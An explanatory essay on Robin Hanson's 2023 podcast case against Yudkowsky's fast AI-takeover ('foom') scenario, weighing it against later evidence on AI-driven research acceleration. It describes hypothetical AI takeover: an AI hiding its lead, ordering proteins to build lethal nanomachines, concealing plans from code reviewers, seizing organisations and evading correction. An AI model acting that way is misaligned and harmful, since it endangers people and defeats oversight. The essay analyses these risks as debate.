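# Robin Hanson's 2023 case against AI doom on Richard Hanania's podcast

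## What did Hanson claim, and what does "less than 1%" cover?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. He came to economics from physics, worked as an AI researcher in Silicon Valley in the 1980s, and later designed prediction markets, where people bet on uncertain events and the price serves as a forecast. Since 2008 he has disputed one account of how AI could destroy humanity. He did so again in March 2023 on the podcast of Richard Hanania, a political scientist and right-wing commentator who founded a think tank, the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology (CSPI). When Hanania asked how likely that account was to be right, Hanson said less than 1%.

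The account comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The disaster he fears begins with what both sides call "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can react. People who follow these arguments often share estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is above 95%. People mean different events when they give a P(doom), which matters a good deal for interpreting Hanson's number.

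### How the interview came about

On 20 February 2023 the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released an interview titled *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The hosts had prepared an agenda that started with ChatGPT, but they dropped it partway through. Yudkowsky had explained why he thought AI would probably kill everyone, and nothing else on the list seemed to matter. They then recorded a warning for the start of the episode, telling listeners to skip it if they were not ready for an existential crisis.

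Yudkowsky's Bankless interview shook Hanania, among others. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania says he was inclined to trust Yudkowsky until he learned that Hanson, whom he also trusted, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI doom for a decade and a half. He tried to get both men on his show, but Yudkowsky did not reply, so listeners hear his argument only as Hanania and Hanson paraphrase it. Hanson had not heard the Bankless interview. He told Hanania that he had heard Yudkowsky "many times before", so his verdict is on an argument he had known since 2008 and does not cover anything Yudkowsky had added that winter.

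Hanson and Yudkowsky held their older debate on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared, mostly in November and December 2008. MIRI later collected the posts, with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman, in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which is 730 pages long according to Haggstrom (2013). The two debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a history that Dai and Crowley edited for the forum LessWrong.

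Hanson summarized his disagreement with Yudkowsky in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He recalled Yudkowsky arguing that if AI arrives in one place, all at once and beyond anyone's influence, people can only affect the outcome beforehand, and since nobody knows when that will happen, they should start now. Hanson agreed that this followed from the scenario, but he gave the scenario a lower probability than Yudkowsky did, though above zero.

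CSPI released the Hanania episode on 13 March 2023 as "Waiting for the Betterness Explosion", though Hanson's own list of appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, dates it a day later. The title comes from a parody Hanson wrote in 2011, which Hanania read aloud on the show. In it, somebody discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to make himself better at everything, including betterness theory, and is soon able to rule the world. Hanson was mocking the same story told about intelligence. Hanania published the transcript under a second title, "Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live", which reads as a reply to the title of the Bankless episode. The conversation lasted about an hour and twenty minutes and also covered consciousness and Hanson's theory of what people treat as sacred.

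Hanson's list has about twenty further interviews, debates and press items on AI risk between then and late August. They include his own appearance on Bankless, the podcast that had started the discussion, in the episode *We're Not Going to Die* (2023).

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that intelligence comes in degrees and that humans are nowhere near the top. People, unlike chimpanzees, can get to the moon because human minds apply to a much wider range of problems. Something could surpass humans in the same way. On Bankless he compared such a mind to Stockfish, a chess program so strong that no human can improve on its moves. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a mind with that advantage over all of humanity together, at every mental task.

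Building AI is one of those tasks. A system that is better at it than people are can write an even better successor, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky said that this "snowballs". Haggstrom, summarising the scenario, says the whole process takes weeks or perhaps only hours.

Such a system would then have a technological lead nobody could challenge, and if it were smart, it would keep that lead secret. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI emails instructions to laboratories that make proteins to order and pays an unwitting person to mix the proteins. The mixture builds microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, and a few days later everyone on Earth dies in the same second. He offered this as a plan that a human could think of, and said the AI might have a better one.

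Yudkowsky argues that engineers do not know how to put a chosen goal into an AI. They can reward it for certain behaviour during training, but it may end up with a different goal. He cites evolution as a precedent. Natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, but it produced creatures who like sex and invented condoms. In his view, an AI whose goals leave people out could harm them without hating them, because it would have uses for the matter they are made of. He gives the example of asking a powerful AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. Nobody today, he says, could get it to do that and be sure that it would not wreck the world along the way.

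Yudkowsky allowed that people could solve alignment with fifty years and unlimited retries. Engineers usually learn how to solve such problems by failing, but he thinks the first serious failure would kill everybody, so nobody could try again.

The last step depends heavily on the second. If improvement is slow, other people and other AI systems keep pace, and somebody notices the trouble while there is time to fix it. Hanson described this dependence similarly to Hanania, saying that an employer can correct a new housekeeper who misunderstands an instruction, but the alignment worry is about a housekeeper who gets her instructions once, in writing, and can never be corrected. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI will improve fast enough to prevent correction. Hanson thought the history of innovation made that very unlikely.

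### The exchange

After a long discussion of foom, Hanania was about to change the subject when he asked Hanson for the probability that Yudkowsky was "completely right and our heads will explode sometime in the near future". Exploding heads were Hanania's running joke for sudden extinction. Hanson replied, "Well, less than 1%."

Hanania laughed and asked whether the chance was less than 0.1%, adding that this "matters for existential risk". It does matter, because with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means 8 million. A government might reasonably spend very different sums on the two risks. "Less than 1%" could mean just under 1%, 0.1%, or one in a billion.

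Hanson did not answer. He raised a "subtler question", whether this would be the right time to work on the problem if there were one, and said he was even more confident that it was not. He thought people would first need to see a more concrete version of the system that might get out of control. Hanania then asked about ChatGPT, and Hanson called it the latest in a series of impressive demonstrations, one roughly every thirty years since the 1930s. An earlier one had drawn him into AI research as a young man. He said ChatGPT was "just not close" to doing most of what a human mind can do.

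Hanania returned to the number, gave up on a more precise one, and settled for more than 99% against. He concluded that, for practical purposes, the danger was probably not worth worrying about. Hanson was a little more cautious. He said anyone who did want to worry should save up resources, watch for a system that might pose the problem, and be ready to act when one appeared.

### What the number leaves out

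Hanania's question has two conditions in it. Yudkowsky has to be completely right, and the disaster has to come soon.

Suppose that thousands of AI systems from competing firms gradually take over the running of the economy, and after thirty years people find that they cannot get control back. Or suppose that a small group uses an obedient AI to design a pathogen. Yudkowsky would be wrong about the mechanism in both cases, but a great many people might still be dead or powerless. Hanson gave no probability for either kind of event in the conversation, though he did discuss whether clever agents are hard to control and was fairly relaxed about it.

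Hanania added the deadline. When the Bankless hosts asked Yudkowsky how close the critical point was, he said, "How the heck would I know?" A deadline makes a large difference to Hanson's answer because, in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He gave an example in which AI arrives all at once, at a random moment, with an average wait of two centuries. The chance of arrival would then be one in 200 in any given year, or a little under 10% over twenty years. Hanson considered a constant yearly rate too generous, but even at that rate, if the arrival had one chance in ten of going the way Yudkowsky describes, the answer to Hanania's question would be just under 1%. A person could therefore give Hanson's answer and still regard foom as a serious possibility for whenever the technology does arrive.

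Hanson does not seem to be that person. A month later, in his essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) for the online magazine *Quillette*, he put the foom scenario at "much less than one percent probability overall" and attached no date to it. The essay is better evidence of his view on foom than the podcast because he chose the wording himself, but its figure still covers only foom.

The largest omission from the "less than 1%" figure is an outcome Hanson expects. Near the end of the episode, he told Hanania what he called his "doom side", which is that competition will keep changing the world and artificial descendants with values unlike ours will replace humans "relatively soon". Hanania was fairly cheerful about this, since it wasn't certain to happen in his lifetime and the successors would have something in common with us, at least for a while. Other people would call it human extinction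 by AI. If Hanson meant what he said, his P(doom) by their definition is well above one half, which is consistent with his giving less than 1% by the definition in Hanania's question.

So Hanson's number can't be compared directly with other people's. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, by any route, within a hundred years. When Hanson's essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that survey answers probably include many slow scenarios without foom. In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 50% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to extinction and about 20% to an AI takeover, with some overlap between the two. His estimate more than halves when the question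 narrows, and Hanania's question was narrower still. To compare Hanson's estimate with either the survey's or Christiano's, one would have to add his probabilities for a later foom, slow loss of control and misuse, which the podcast doesn't give, and then decide whether the artificial descendants count.

People who repeat Hanson's estimate tend to drop its qualifications. In his introduction to the transcript, Hanania writes that Hanson gives less than a 1% chance to a fast AI takeoff that ends the world, but he doesn't mention the near future. By July 2024, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira was summarising Hanson's position as "P(doom) < 1%" and comparing it with his own figure of around 50%. Hanson may well accept that summary for sudden catastrophes, but nothing he told Hanania supports it for AI catastrophes in general.

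### Why there is no calculation behind it

Hanson did not derive the figure on the podcast or say why not, but his way of arguing suggests a reason. He asks how often anything like foom has happened and answers that it never has. This indicates that the probability should be low, but gives no frequency from which to calculate it.

Hanson comes closest to explaining his estimate in the *Quillette* essay, where he says the scenario "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions." In his account, a single project must make a very large technological jump that improves abilities across the board, and the jump must stay secret. The AI must also become an agent with its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and the owners who test and monitor it must fail to notice. He doesn't assign a probability to any of these assumptions.

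A list like this can easily produce a small probability, but the result depends heavily on the estimate for each condition. If five conditions must all hold, and each has a 40% chance once the earlier ones are in place, the combined probability is about 1%. At 25% each, it drops to about 0.1%, so the gap between Hanson's answer and Hanania's follow-up question is the difference between 40% and 25% on judgements that nobody can make with much precision. At 90% each, which someone who found Yudkowsky persuasive might choose, the result is 59%. These inputs are illustrations, not Hanson's estimates. The conditions are also related, since an AI capable enough to make a great leap might be good at hiding what it wants, so multiplying them as if they were independent gives an answer that is too low.

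## Why did Hanson think no single AI would suddenly overtake the world?

Hanson did not calculate his number, so he argued by comparison with familiar things such as supermarkets and coal plants. When Hanania asked for his main argument, he started with the history of innovation. Most innovations make a modest difference to one region or industry, and the world grows through the sum of many of them. He argued that foom, in which a single AI suddenly overtakes the world, would be a huge exception, and that it would start in a venture most people had never heard of. Hanson's prior, meaning the probability he gives a claim before he weighs its specific arguments, was very low because "that just doesn't happen".

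### The prior from past innovation

The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly steadily from year to year, with an occasional jump. Hanson takes this as a sign of many small improvements and a few large ones. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that academic citations follow much the same pattern in every field, with most papers getting few citations and the most cited papers collecting a fairly small share of the total. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, seemed to him a large advance, but one in line with the large advances of the previous seventy years of computing.

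In Hanson's account of history, the largest innovations led to the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each made the economy grow much faster. In an early March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he stressed that large parts of the existing world sped up together in those cases, whereas in a foom scenario one tiny part leaves the rest behind.

Hanson thought foom required both an extraordinary growth rate and some reason why nobody else would match it. A venture that produces 1/100,000 of world output, or roughly a billion dollars a year, needs about 17 doublings to match today's world economy. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, and at that rate the venture would take about 250 years. To do it in a week, it would have to double every ten hours. If everybody else also doubled every ten hours, the venture would still have 1/100,000 of the total at the end of the week.

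Hanania objected that the idea had persuaded many clever people who don't join apocalyptic cults. He said they find each step of the argument solid, and that a good enough argument should be able to overcome a prior. Hanson replied that somebody still had to explain why this one system would improve so much faster than everything around it.

The rise of humans, part of Hanson's own history of growth, is awkward for his argument because chimpanzees did not share in the growth that followed. Hanson told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that a few modest improvements let humans copy one another and so accumulate culture. That account fits his view because it involves no single brilliant design, but it also means that modest improvements took one species past a threshold and the others never caught up. Still, the process took many thousands of years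 and a whole population shared the gains, so it is a better precedent for AI systems in general overtaking humans than for one machine doing so in a week.

### Walmart as a superintelligence

Hanson said that "any ordinary corporation is a superintelligence of sorts". It can do far more than any one person, and it improves itself, but slowly and against competitors. Hanania liked the comparison and applied it to Walmart, but wondered whether an AI might be different because it is all code. Hanson answered that people already use code to improve code whenever they can, just as they use it to improve warehouses. He thought current growth already reflects everybody using everything available. For growth to accelerate suddenly, somebody would have to find a much easier way of doing something very important.

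Hanania then argued that human societies improve enormously faster than chimpanzee societies, so a being smarter than us might improve faster than we do by a similar factor. Hanson replied that some firms in today's economy already have smarter staff than others, but investors put money wherever improvement is cheapest, until an extra dollar earns about the same everywhere after allowing for risk. So a fund that simply bought the smartest companies would not beat other funds.

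This doesn't really meet the objection. The difference between a clever firm and an ordinary one is tiny next to the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and the staff of both firms think at human speed. Walmart can't make ten thousand copies of its best logistics manager overnight, but the owner of a program with the same skills could, given enough computers. The comparison is more useful as a reminder that large systems are hard to run. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that a system that outgrew the world would also have to manage enormous internal coordination problems.

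Individual firms can grow much faster than the world economy for a while. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought that revenue from the most advanced AI seemed to be accelerating because of one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But Anthropic had caught up with its rival OpenAI, so he thought its growth might slow to the industry's rate, as Hanson would expect.

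### Is there a knob for intelligence?

The "betterness" parody mocks the idea that "better" is a quantity someone can increase. Hanania thought intelligence was a more solid concept. He asked why something couldn't out-reason humans on any question, as humans do ants.

Hanson argued that an AI has no single thing it can adjust to make itself smarter. He said that a word like "nice" describes our reaction to the world, and we have no knob to turn that makes the world nicer. He granted that intelligence describes something real, the ability to do many mental tasks, but he compared it to the wealth of a firm or a country, which sums up many separate capacities. Telling an AI to make itself smarter is then like telling Walmart to make itself richer, which its managers would gladly do if they knew how.

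Hanson had told AI Impacts that people who believe intelligence has a simple core tend to think of the mathematician John von Neumann and assume that about five things in his head were better, when it could have been 100,000. He also said that examples of big, single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view.

AI developers may have found something fairly close to such a knob in reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. This one idea helps with mathematics, programming and much else. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it looked at, seemingly because of these models. Performance jumped once and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as before, though Epoch AI says that several other curves also fit the data well.

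It did not stay with one company, however. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese reasoning model with open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. It came out 130 days after a proprietary model had first reached its score, according to Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### Lenat's hierarchy and the shortage of data

Hanson took his next argument from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher known for two early programs, AM and Eurisko. Lenat arranged knowledge in a hierarchy, with a few very abstract ideas at the top and many specific facts below. To run a coal plant, for example, you need some thermodynamics, but you also need to know where the pipes come in and who is working on Tuesday. General facts about energy are useful in far more places than facts about one plant, but there are few of them. Hanson thought that most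 useful knowledge is specific, and that this stays true, though less strongly, if you give more weight to the discoveries with more impact. An AI that was superb at general theory would still need the specifics, and it would have to learn many of them by trying things in the world, which is slow.

Hanania offered germ theory as a counterexample, saying he would rather know it than all of a surgeon's special techniques. Hanson answered that theory often comes after practice and is of little use without it. People built steam engines first, then worked out thermodynamics to explain them. Even with thermodynamics, an engineer has to know the temperatures at which different materials melt. The ancient Greeks knew that steam could push things, but they lacked the other parts of an industrial revolution.

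He then claimed that most firms trying to use AI find they have too little data, and would do better with a linear regression, which fits a straight line to a few numbers. This was a reasonable description of machine learning when each firm had to train a model on its own records, but it is now outdated. A firm can rent a model that somebody else has trained on a vast amount of text and explain its own problem in a page or two, without supplying any training data. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Simon Willison (October 2026) gave the price of one Chinese model as $2 for every million tokens (pieces of words) it reads and $10 for every million it writes.

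A low price doesn't prove that the customer gains much, and somebody still has to tell the rented model where the pipes come in. Lenat's point therefore holds up better than the remark about data. Hanson had even mentioned the way around the data shortage when he said that an AI could learn from data on people who already know the world. The text on the internet is a very large collection of such data.

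### Would faster researchers mean faster growth?

Hanania said that believers in foom would reply that the AI "thinks a million times faster than you". Hanson answered that a company with 100,000 employees doesn't grow 100,000 times faster. He said that doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily double economic growth, so making researchers run twice as fast would not double growth.

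The premise is sound. In a simple model of diminishing returns, the pace of research is proportional to N^0.5, where N is the number of researchers and the exponent is illustrative. Twice as many researchers make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it only ten times as fast. Returns diminish because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results.

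But the conclusion doesn't follow, because speeding up workers has a different effect from adding more of them. Suppose a proof takes ten one-month steps, each depending on the one before. A second mathematician may not save any time, but a single mathematician who thinks twice as fast finishes in five months. If N researchers and all their experiments run s times faster, the pace of research is s × N^0.5, so doubling s doubles the pace.

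In practice, faster thinking doesn't by itself speed up the experiments. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at the AI evaluation group METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of AI research is the researchers' speed to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers have to work about 3.5 times faster to double the pace.

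| Size of the increase | More researchers | Researchers and experiments both faster | Only the researchers faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 10 | 100 | 13 |

The last column uses the formula from Kwa. It supports Hanson's conclusion, since researchers who are twice as fast don't double the pace of progress, but the reason is one he gave elsewhere in the conversation, that getting answers from the world takes time. The result is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because researchers 100 times faster would make a century of progress at the old pace in about eight years. The formula may well fail at such speeds. If experiments took up half of every project and nothing could shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace.

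### Why foom stories need nanotechnology

Even a brilliant plan takes time to carry out. Someone who designs a better tank has to clear ground and build a factory, which Hanson noted can take years. A story in which an AI takes over within a week can therefore have "only fast things in it". He thought this was why such stories so often turn to nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things by placing each atom exactly where the designer wants it. Such a factory might fit in a shoebox and could make more factories like itself.

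Hanson said that his friend Eric Drexler had argued persuasively, in books going back to the 1980s, that no law of physics forbids nanofactories. A nanofactory could make another, but nobody has built the first, and Hanson guessed that doing so might take at least another forty years. Foom requires the AI to skip those years by calculation alone. If designing a nanofactory means making things in a laboratory, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, the AI has to wait for those experiments too.

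Hanania suggested that a patient superintelligence could let humans do the work and then steal the results. Hanson replied that by then everybody would have nanotechnology, including detectors and defences, so the AI would need much better designs than everyone else. It would also have to hide its plans for decades from an organisation that was testing it and reading its code. Hanson asked where a program that schedules taxis could hold a plot to take over the world without any programmer seeing it. This argument is weaker for a modern language model, because its abilities lie in billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code.

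Yudkowsky's example partly avoids the problem of the first factory because his AI starts with proteins from existing laboratories, but the AI still has to get the design right with almost no experiments. A takeover over ten years would not need nanotechnology, so this argument only counts against a sudden takeover.

### AI that does AI research

Hanson asked how an AI could become smarter simply by wanting to. AI developers have since partly answered this by using their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this work AI does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, reported that by this measure Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models did the rating,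 and all the rated work had some human involvement.

Doing more of the work doesn't necessarily speed up progress, so METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study the question. The news site Bot Mutiny summarised their findings in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

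AI does speed up its own improvement somewhat, probably more than Hanson expected. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all of a lab's research, the first doubling of its ability takes a year, and each doubling makes it work twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory an endless series of doublings fits into four years. If each takes three times as much research, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows down.

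Whether an explosion occurs can depend on computing power. By the formula above, doubling the speed of AI researchers without adding computers raises the pace only 1.46 times. In the first example, the second doubling would then take slightly more than a year, and there would be no explosion. However, Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by itself would raise the research input about 1.6 times annually. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) says that some economic models predict many years of progress within months. That would be far outside Hanson's experience of innovation, though still much slower than a takeover in a week.

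### The gap between developers

Foom also requires one developer to pull far ahead of the others, and the public evidence on this supports Hanson. In October 2026 Willison listed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for leading models. Anthropic's best model had 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot had 55, and the OpenAI and Google models on his list had 53 each. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Raschka estimated that on 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

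These comparisons cover only models the public can use, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it apparently believes it knows useful things its rivals don't. Hanson's argument holds only if others learn such secrets, through leaks or rediscovery, before the secrets make a decisive difference. So far, others seem to have learned them within months.

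Whether a few months is soon enough depends on how fast AI improves. A rival 93 days behind has about 84% of the leader's ability if ability doubles every year, but only about one ten-thousandth if it doubles every week.

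## What did Hanson expect instead, and how would AI be kept under control?

Hanson rejected foom but still expected rapid economic change. In a blog post of 3 March 2023, ten days before the episode came out, he forecast that within the next few centuries the world economy would go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it would double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause. He didn't lay out this forecast on the podcast, but much of what he said there about controlling AI assumes something like it.

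### A decade of acceleration

Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. By his rough estimates, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming economy about every 1,000, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each change of mode therefore multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

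Two earlier jumps are a small sample from which to predict a third, but Hanson had another reason to expect one. He thought a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months. On the Jim Rutt Show, he said the time it takes to grow humans is a big limit on today's economy. Software that can do the work would remove that limit.

An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows by about 4.7% a year, while one that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold a year. If the doubling time fell smoothly by about a third each year, it would go from fifteen years to three months in a decade. World output would roughly double in the first five years and grow nearly tenfold in the last year.

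This growth is slow only compared with foom, and it happens across the whole economy. Hanson thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal whether AI systems were misbehaving. But on the path just described, most of the growth comes in the last two years, so the useful warning might be much shorter than ten years. He added that another, even faster growth mode might follow within a year or two.

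### Thirty-year bursts and the 2026 evidence

Hanson did not think any of this was near, because he saw the excitement over ChatGPT as one of the bursts of interest in AI that he said came about every thirty years. He told Hanania that he had been "duped and wrong" when the burst of the early 1980s drew him to Silicon Valley, and he expected another in thirty years. The spacing is loose, and the list of booms he gave AI Impacts in 2019 (the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, the 1990s and the present) omits the early 1980s.

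Hanson judged ChatGPT by whether it could do almost everything a human mind can do. "Just not close" was a fair answer in March 2023, but it is harder to defend for the systems of late 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software. It also reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

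Any single estimate of this kind is rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave one model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The models are also weaker on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People were also still better at judging philosophical arguments. So AI does not yet meet Hanson's standard, but it is much closer than one would expect if the technology were a century away, as he thought in 2019.

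Some forecasters now expect AI to meet something like that standard very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

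Their largest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of AI causing a speed-up that large was less than 4%. After such a surprise, they may be overcorrecting. But even if their forecast is twenty years too early, Hanson's guess of at least a century would still be much too long.

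The transition could begin this decade and still spread across the whole economy, as Hanson expected, so an early start would be consistent with his growth path. But it would leave much less time to work out how to control the systems that drive it.

### Genies and housekeepers

Yudkowsky's strawberry example puzzled Hanania. He asked why an AI's makers couldn't just tell it not to make them regret creating it, if it understood people well enough to manipulate whole nations. Hanson pointed out that an AI could obey by rearranging people's brains so that they never regretted anything. Hanania then proposed giving the AI a 300-page book of instructions and telling it to act like a wise judge wherever the book was unclear.

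Hanson cared less about how good the instructions were than about whether anyone could correct them, as in his example of the housekeeper. The genie is dangerous because it can do anything and nobody can take back a wish. Without foom, neither would be true of an AI. If a million AIs had similar abilities, the one copying the strawberry would have to do it without angering the others.

Hanson said that people worried about AIs with goals could also use AIs without goals, since nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools. This argument is much less convincing now that AI companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, because customers want the whole job done.

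Correction works if somebody notices the mistake and the AI neither hides it nor resists. The argument about a million AIs also depends on their behaving independently. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson called it quite implausible that advanced AIs would all combine against everyone else. But they may not need to combine, because a million copies of one model have had the same training and can make the same mistake at the same time.

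### Law before values

Hanson told Hanania that he would rather AI obeyed the law, whereas most people working on alignment want it to have good values. Similarly, someone choosing a foreign country to retire to might like the locals to share her values, but she should care more about whether they respect her property. If they do, she can live among them without knowing what they want.

He had first made this argument in 2009, after asking his students what kind of robots they would like. Most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Hanson thought this was as foolish as wanting stupid immigrants, because capable robots would make better trading partners. Once robots far surpassed humans, people would have few skills to sell and would live off what they owned, like retirees. He hoped the robots would deal with humans under the same laws they used among themselves. Robbing humans would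 then weaken laws that the robots needed for their own dealings.

All of this depends on the law still binding AIs that are stronger than any human police force or army. Other AIs would have to enforce it, and they would need a reason to extend its protection to humans. The precedent of European settlers in North America is discouraging, because they respected one another's title deeds while taking land from the people who already lived there, and their own property law survived. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson conceded that war and theft still happen and that nobody can guarantee their long decline will continue.

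Even perfect enforcement protects only people who own something. Hanson argued that modest savings today could support many descendants. If the economy grows sixteenfold in a year, a small share of it makes its owner rich, but people who have only their labour to sell may end up with nothing.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that law matters more than values when each party wants things only for itself. But people who want an AI to share their values want it to care about them, not just live peacefully alongside them. The reply compares this to having the whole world economy want to please you rather than just trade with you. Hanson's arrangement gives up on that care and relies on a rule that people already know how to write.

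### Does a smarter agent take more?

Hanson's other argument drew on the principal-agent problem in economics, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to serve your interests (the principal's) rather than their own. Some people who worry about AI say the problem gets worse as the agent gets smarter, since a smart agent can outwit you. Hanson told Hanania that economists know several things that make agents harder to control, but intelligence isn't one of them. Most people hiring a butler or a driver, for example, would prefer a clever one.

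He had made the case at greater length in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, and people gradually lose control of where society is going. Hanson read this as a claim that the principal-agent problem would become catastrophic. He thought it more plausible that losses grow in proportion to the work agents do, so doubling the work would roughly double both your gains and your losses. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which he took to mean infinitely smart ones, yet even those agents take only a modest amount. He also imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be better off with dim ones.

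The models are weaker evidence than he suggests. They seldom include an agent who is smarter than the principal. Typically both are perfectly rational, and the principal knows what the agent might do and can write a contract that a court will enforce. A person dealing with a superhuman AI may have none of these advantages. The monarch example is a better test, but real monarchs would be evidence only if somebody checked whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones.

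Hanson's own list of what makes agents difficult is also less reassuring than his conclusion. The list includes hidden actions, difficulty of replacement, and easy coordination among agents. AI could make all three problems worse even if intelligence by itself did no harm. Hanson allowed that AI might be special in some way, but thought the burden of proof lay with those who said so.

In the March 2023 post, Hanson said he thought AI might raise control rents two- or fourfold. These rents are what leaders or agents take for themselves because those they serve cannot fully control them. He thought humans could tolerate the increase in an economy growing so fast. If agents now take 10% of what an organisation produces, a fourfold rise would leave everyone else with 60% instead of 90%, and an economy that doubles every three months would make up the difference in under two months. But if agents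 now take 25%, a fourfold rise would leave everyone else with nothing. Hanson said only that today's rents were "non-trivial", and he didn't derive his estimate of a two- or fourfold rise.

Hanson expected the occasional AI to seize the organisation it was running, as generals and managers sometimes do now. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he wrote that if another firm lost control of its AI, that would mostly be that firm's problem, and liability insurance could cover any harm to bystanders. This works as long as each organisation is a small part of the world and the seizures are unrelated. If thousands of firms rent the same few models, one flaw could affect them all at once and cause more harm than any insurer could pay for.

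### Save up, then pivot

Hanson thought people learn to control things by using them, so he saw little point in working on AI control early. He asked Hanania to imagine somebody in 1500 who foresaw tanks, nuclear weapons and giant corporations, and wanted to advise the people who would have to manage them. That person could reason about weapons in the abstract, or study the closest thing available, perhaps a windmill, and ask what to do if its owner got into a fight. Hanson thought alignment researchers were in the same position, because they either theorised about agents in general or practised on language models, whose faults he considered too minor to teach them much about the big problem.

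This was why he advised people to save up and be "ready to pivot" to a concrete problem, because savings grow and a later researcher would know what to study. He also told AI Impacts that too much early alarm might lead the public to ignore the warnings when they mattered.

Waiting pays much better over a century than over a few years. At 5% interest, a dollar set aside grows to about $130 in a hundred years, but only $1.22 in four. Money also can't buy experienced researchers at short notice. Hanson accepted this in 2019, when he said that the time to build a field is just before you need it, but he was confident that the need was far off. If the forecasts for 2027 are roughly right, the time to build the field had already come when he spoke to Hanania. The windmill comparison is also weaker, because the systems that now cause concern were developed directly from the language models of 2023.

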